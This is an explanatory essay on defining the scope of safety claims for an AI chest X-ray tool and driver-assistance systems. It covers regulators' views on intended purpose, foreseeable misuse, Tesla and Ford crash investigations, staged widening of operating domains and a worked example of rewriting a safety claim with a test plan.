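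Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify with finite data that a group needs no further division, so developers have to rely on what seems plausible. Relying on plausibility fails when nobody suspects the attribute that matters, as with the chest drains that caused the pneumothorax model's errors.

A distinction also has to be observable, or nobody can tell whether a case is inside the scope. The US National Transportation Safety Board noted in 2017 that cars could already determine what type of road they were on and whether it suited their driver assistance, so road type is a usable condition.

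But a condition that is too hard to apply in a scope statement may still be worth testing. Emphysema, a lung disease common among smokers, can create large pockets of air that look like a collapsed lung. Many patients don't know they have it, so "not for patients with emphysema" would be hard to apply. A developer who therefore never tested the system on these patients would miss a likely source of false alarms. It would be better to run the test and warn radiologists about the result, even if the scope statement doesn't mention the disease.

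The MHRA provides the clearest support for asking about evidence, because it wants makers to include only uses for which they can show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If a developer can find only six patients with a rare lung disease, promising a separate miss rate for them is of little use.

However, the criterion works only for adding promises, not exclusions, because a lack of evidence is sometimes the reason to exclude a group. If the developer has no images of children, it can't promise anything about children, and the statement should explicitly exclude them.

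Finally, someone must be able to act on the distinction, though they may not always do so. For example, a radiographer can send a patient to a different machine, and a hospital can have certain images read sooner. The MHRA considers an intended purpose vague if the maker doesn't explain how the software's output should influence clinical decisions.

### Use outside the scope

In medicine, *off-label use* means using an approved drug or device for a purpose or a patient that its label doesn't cover. American law generally leaves this to the doctor's judgement, though it restricts how manufacturers may promote it. Doctors often have good reasons for off-label use. For example, trials tend to enrol adults, so a doctor treating a child may have no treatment labelled for children.

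The MHRA expects a specific intended purpose to reduce misuse and off-label use, but makers must also write down scenarios of reasonably foreseeable misuse and take them into account in the design. The EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

If all of a hospital's X-rays go to the same computer system, the developer can easily foresee that the hospital will run images from portable machines through the X-ray tool. The developer can't disclaim responsibility for this use just because the statement specifies "fixed machines".

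Driver assistance shows what can happen when a system relies on users to enforce its scope. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry's trailer at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The lorry was turning left across the road, and its driver should have given way. The Tesla was running Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, so Tesla advised owners to use it only on limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, but the road at Williston had ordinary junctions.

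The NTSB found that the lorry driver and the car driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Tesla's software restricted Autopilot by speed, seat-belt use and whether there was a vehicle ahead, but not by type of road, although the car had the GPS and map data to determine it. The NTSB concluded that the risk of misuse remains unless such systems restrict themselves to suitable conditions. It recommended that manufacturers build in these limits, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, develop a way to verify them.

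Tesla changed its software so that the timing of hands-off-the-wheel warnings depended on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" for verifying the limits, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

NHTSA later investigated Autopilot itself. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It sets aside 489 of them, for instance because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault, and sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

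- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard;
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering;
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain.

Tesla had advised against using Autopilot in slippery conditions. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These figures show that many drivers used Autopilot in conditions Tesla had advised against, or without paying attention. Without knowing how many miles people drove with it, we can't tell from these figures whether it was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

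In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles to improve the warnings. By January 2026 it had updated nearly 99 per cent of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another to find out whether the remedy was adequate.

### A boundary that held and still wasn't enough

Ford's BlueCruise system instead lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads that Ford has approved, and the software enforces this by location. In early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars on motorways at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises the location limit. Both cars were on approved roads, so the limit had worked as designed.

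The approved roads included situations the cars were poorly equipped for. The NTSB judged that the combination of a stationary vehicle, high speed and darkness was probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. The Philadelphia crash also happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, where the Ford was travelling at about 72 mph. Ford's map distinguished approved roads from other roads, but BlueCruise made no allowance for work zones on the approved roads.

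Adding "not in work zones" seems to have been worthwhile by most of the criteria. Narrow lanes plausibly increase the risk, the 45 mph signs were clearly visible to the car's camera, and software could have reduced the speed or asked the driver to hold the wheel. The work-zone crash is weak evidence for the addition, though, because the driver was also impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The addition would not have applied to the San Antonio crash, which happened on an ordinary stretch of motorway when the driver had looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds.

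If an important condition is hard to observe, a developer can sometimes make it less dangerous by limiting another condition. For example, writing "no stationary cars ahead" into a scope statement wouldn't help, because drivers don't know about such cars in advance. Speed is easier to control, so the NTSB recommended federal guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.

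Drivers may also ignore instructions they know about. The NTSB says that people often use these systems in ways that differ considerably from the manufacturer's manual. In one study it cites, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

### Narrow claims, blame and missing groups

The Williston crash did not count against the claim that Autopilot was safe on limited-access roads. A narrow claim can therefore remain unrefuted after a long series of deaths, while the manufacturer blames each driver for ignoring the manual. Some of those drivers will have behaved recklessly, but the manufacturer still shares responsibility if it could have foreseen the behaviour and prevented it cheaply, however narrowly it worded the claim.

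Narrow wording can also leave out people for whom nobody has collected data. If the X-ray tool's statement covers patients only up to age 89, a hospital has no assurance about a 93-year-old. The developer may have little commercial reason to recruit more people of that age, so the gap can last for years. Children, pregnant women and people with rare diseases are in a similar position.

The reply is that a narrow claim supported by evidence is better than a broad one that isn't. Adding "and children" to the statement would only mislead doctors into thinking the system had been tested on children. The MHRA agrees, and says that excluding a population until there is more evidence can be critical to safety.

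The reply is right about what the developer should promise, but the developer should still find out what happens to the excluded groups, especially if hospitals are likely to use the tool on them anyway. The developer could also distinguish between patients on whom the tool often fails and patients on whom nobody has tested it. These exclusions usually look identical on a label, but they mean different things to a doctor at night with no radiologist to call.

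### Widening the scope in stages

One way to reduce the cost of a narrow start is to treat it as temporary. Fraunhofer IESE describes a company that deploys its system in a small ODD to limit the initial risk, then extends the ODD to reach more customers. Tesla is doing something like this with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that Tesla began commercial service with a small number of the cars in Austin in September 2026, and plans to add vehicles and places gradually. (NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified that the car meets federal standards, which is a separate question from where it may drive.)

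Success at one stage is only limited evidence for the next. A thousand good results on fixed machines don't show that the X-ray tool works on portable ones. Before relying on it there, the developer needs evidence from portable machines, which it could gather by running the tool on portable images while doctors read them as usual, without seeing its output. Setting the pass mark before looking at the results also helps, because a company that has already promised customers the extension to portable machines will be tempted to judge the results good enough.

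An extension can invalidate parts of the safety argument that seem unrelated to it. Portable machines are mostly for patients who can't get out of bed. When a patient lies on their back, the air around a collapsed lung tends to collect at the front of the chest instead of the top, so it looks different on the X-ray. Testing the tool on portable images would show whether this difference affects its miss rate. But even if the miss rate were unchanged, the safety argument would have a gap, because it also relies on a radiologist opening each image before the patient leaves the department, and a patient X-rayed on a ward never enters the department.

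Fraunhofer IESE's proposal is meant to catch this kind of problem. Engineers link each feature of the environment to the parts of the safety work that depend on it, such as hazard analyses and requirements. When someone changes the ODD, software follows the links and lists what needs to be reviewed. Engineers also group features of different places under shared concepts so that the places can be compared. "Humans at risk" might include both workers in a warehouse and pedestrians on a street, so a company moving its vehicles from one to the other can see which earlier work might carry over. The institute says it has tried its methods in projects with industry, but gives no figures on how many problems they catch. The methods also can't flag a dependency that nobody recorded.

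### Rewriting "safe for clinical use"

Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool starts with this claim:

*"The tool is safe for clinical use."*

It first needs to state what counts as failure, and how much failure is acceptable:

*"In clinical use, the tool misses fewer than 5 per cent of collapsed lungs."*

This has a number, but "clinical use" still covers almost anything. The developer adds the purpose and the reader:

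*"When a hospital uses the tool to flag suspected pneumothorax, and a radiologist opens every image before the patient leaves the department, the tool misses fewer than 5 per cent of collapsed lungs."*

The radiologist limits the harm that can result when the tool misses a collapsed lung, but doesn't change how often that happens. If images wait too long, a manager can change the rota.

Next come the machines and patients. The tool missed 12 of 120 collapsed lungs on portable machines, twice the promised limit, so the developer restricts the claim to fixed ones. All the test patients were aged 18 to 89, and the developer restricts the claim to those ages too. It then considers three further distinctions:

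| Distinction | Does it change the risk? | Can anyone observe it in time? | Is there evidence? | Can anyone act on it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain or none | Very probably | Yes, the radiographer can see the tube | Obtainable, but many existing images show drains | Yes, the hospital can leave these patients out | Add |
| Large or small pneumothorax | Very probably | No, not before somebody has found it | Yes | No | Reject |
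| Under 65, or 65 and over | Unclear on fixed machines | Yes, from the date of birth | Too little | Yes, a radiologist can read older patients' images first | Leave open |

The developer adds "without a chest drain" because a tool that has learned to detect the drain will seem better than it is. This condition excludes much of the existing evidence. If drains are as common among the 600 test cases as they were in the CXR14 test set, only about 120 cases remain, and about eight of those involve older patients X-rayed on fixed machines.

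The size of the pneumothorax belongs in the test report rather than the scope statement. Nobody can sort patients by size before the pneumothorax has been found, but a radiologist would want to know if most of the missed ones were small.

It is unclear whether age itself affects the miss rate. The higher rate in older patients may be due to portable machines, which were used for 60 of the 100 older patients but only 60 of the 500 younger ones. On fixed machines, the rate was 2.5 per cent in both age groups. Eight usable cases are too few to settle the question, so the developer makes no separate promise for older patients and plans to collect more images.

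The statement now reads:

*"For flagging suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays of patients aged 18 to 89 without a chest drain, taken from back to front on fixed digital machines, where a radiologist opens the image before the patient leaves the department. In these conditions, the tool misses fewer than 5 per cent of collapsed lungs. Do not use it on images from portable machines, where it missed 12 of 120. It has no test results for patients under 18 or over 89."*

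The developer can make the software reject files showing that the image came from a portable machine or that the patient is outside the age range. A busy radiographer then only has to remember to confirm that the patient has no drain.

The new claim needs new test cases. The developer and the hospital could agree to test the tool on the next 200 collapsed lungs that meet the conditions, with a panel deciding which cases qualify before seeing the tool's answers. They would reject the claim if the tool missed 16 or more. A tool with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would miss that many about 4 per cent of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would do so about 86 per cent of the time. Four misses or fewer would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, and with five to 15 they would collect more cases. If the claim is rejected, the developer can't attribute the misses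 to inappropriate use, because the panel has already judged all 200 cases to be within scope.
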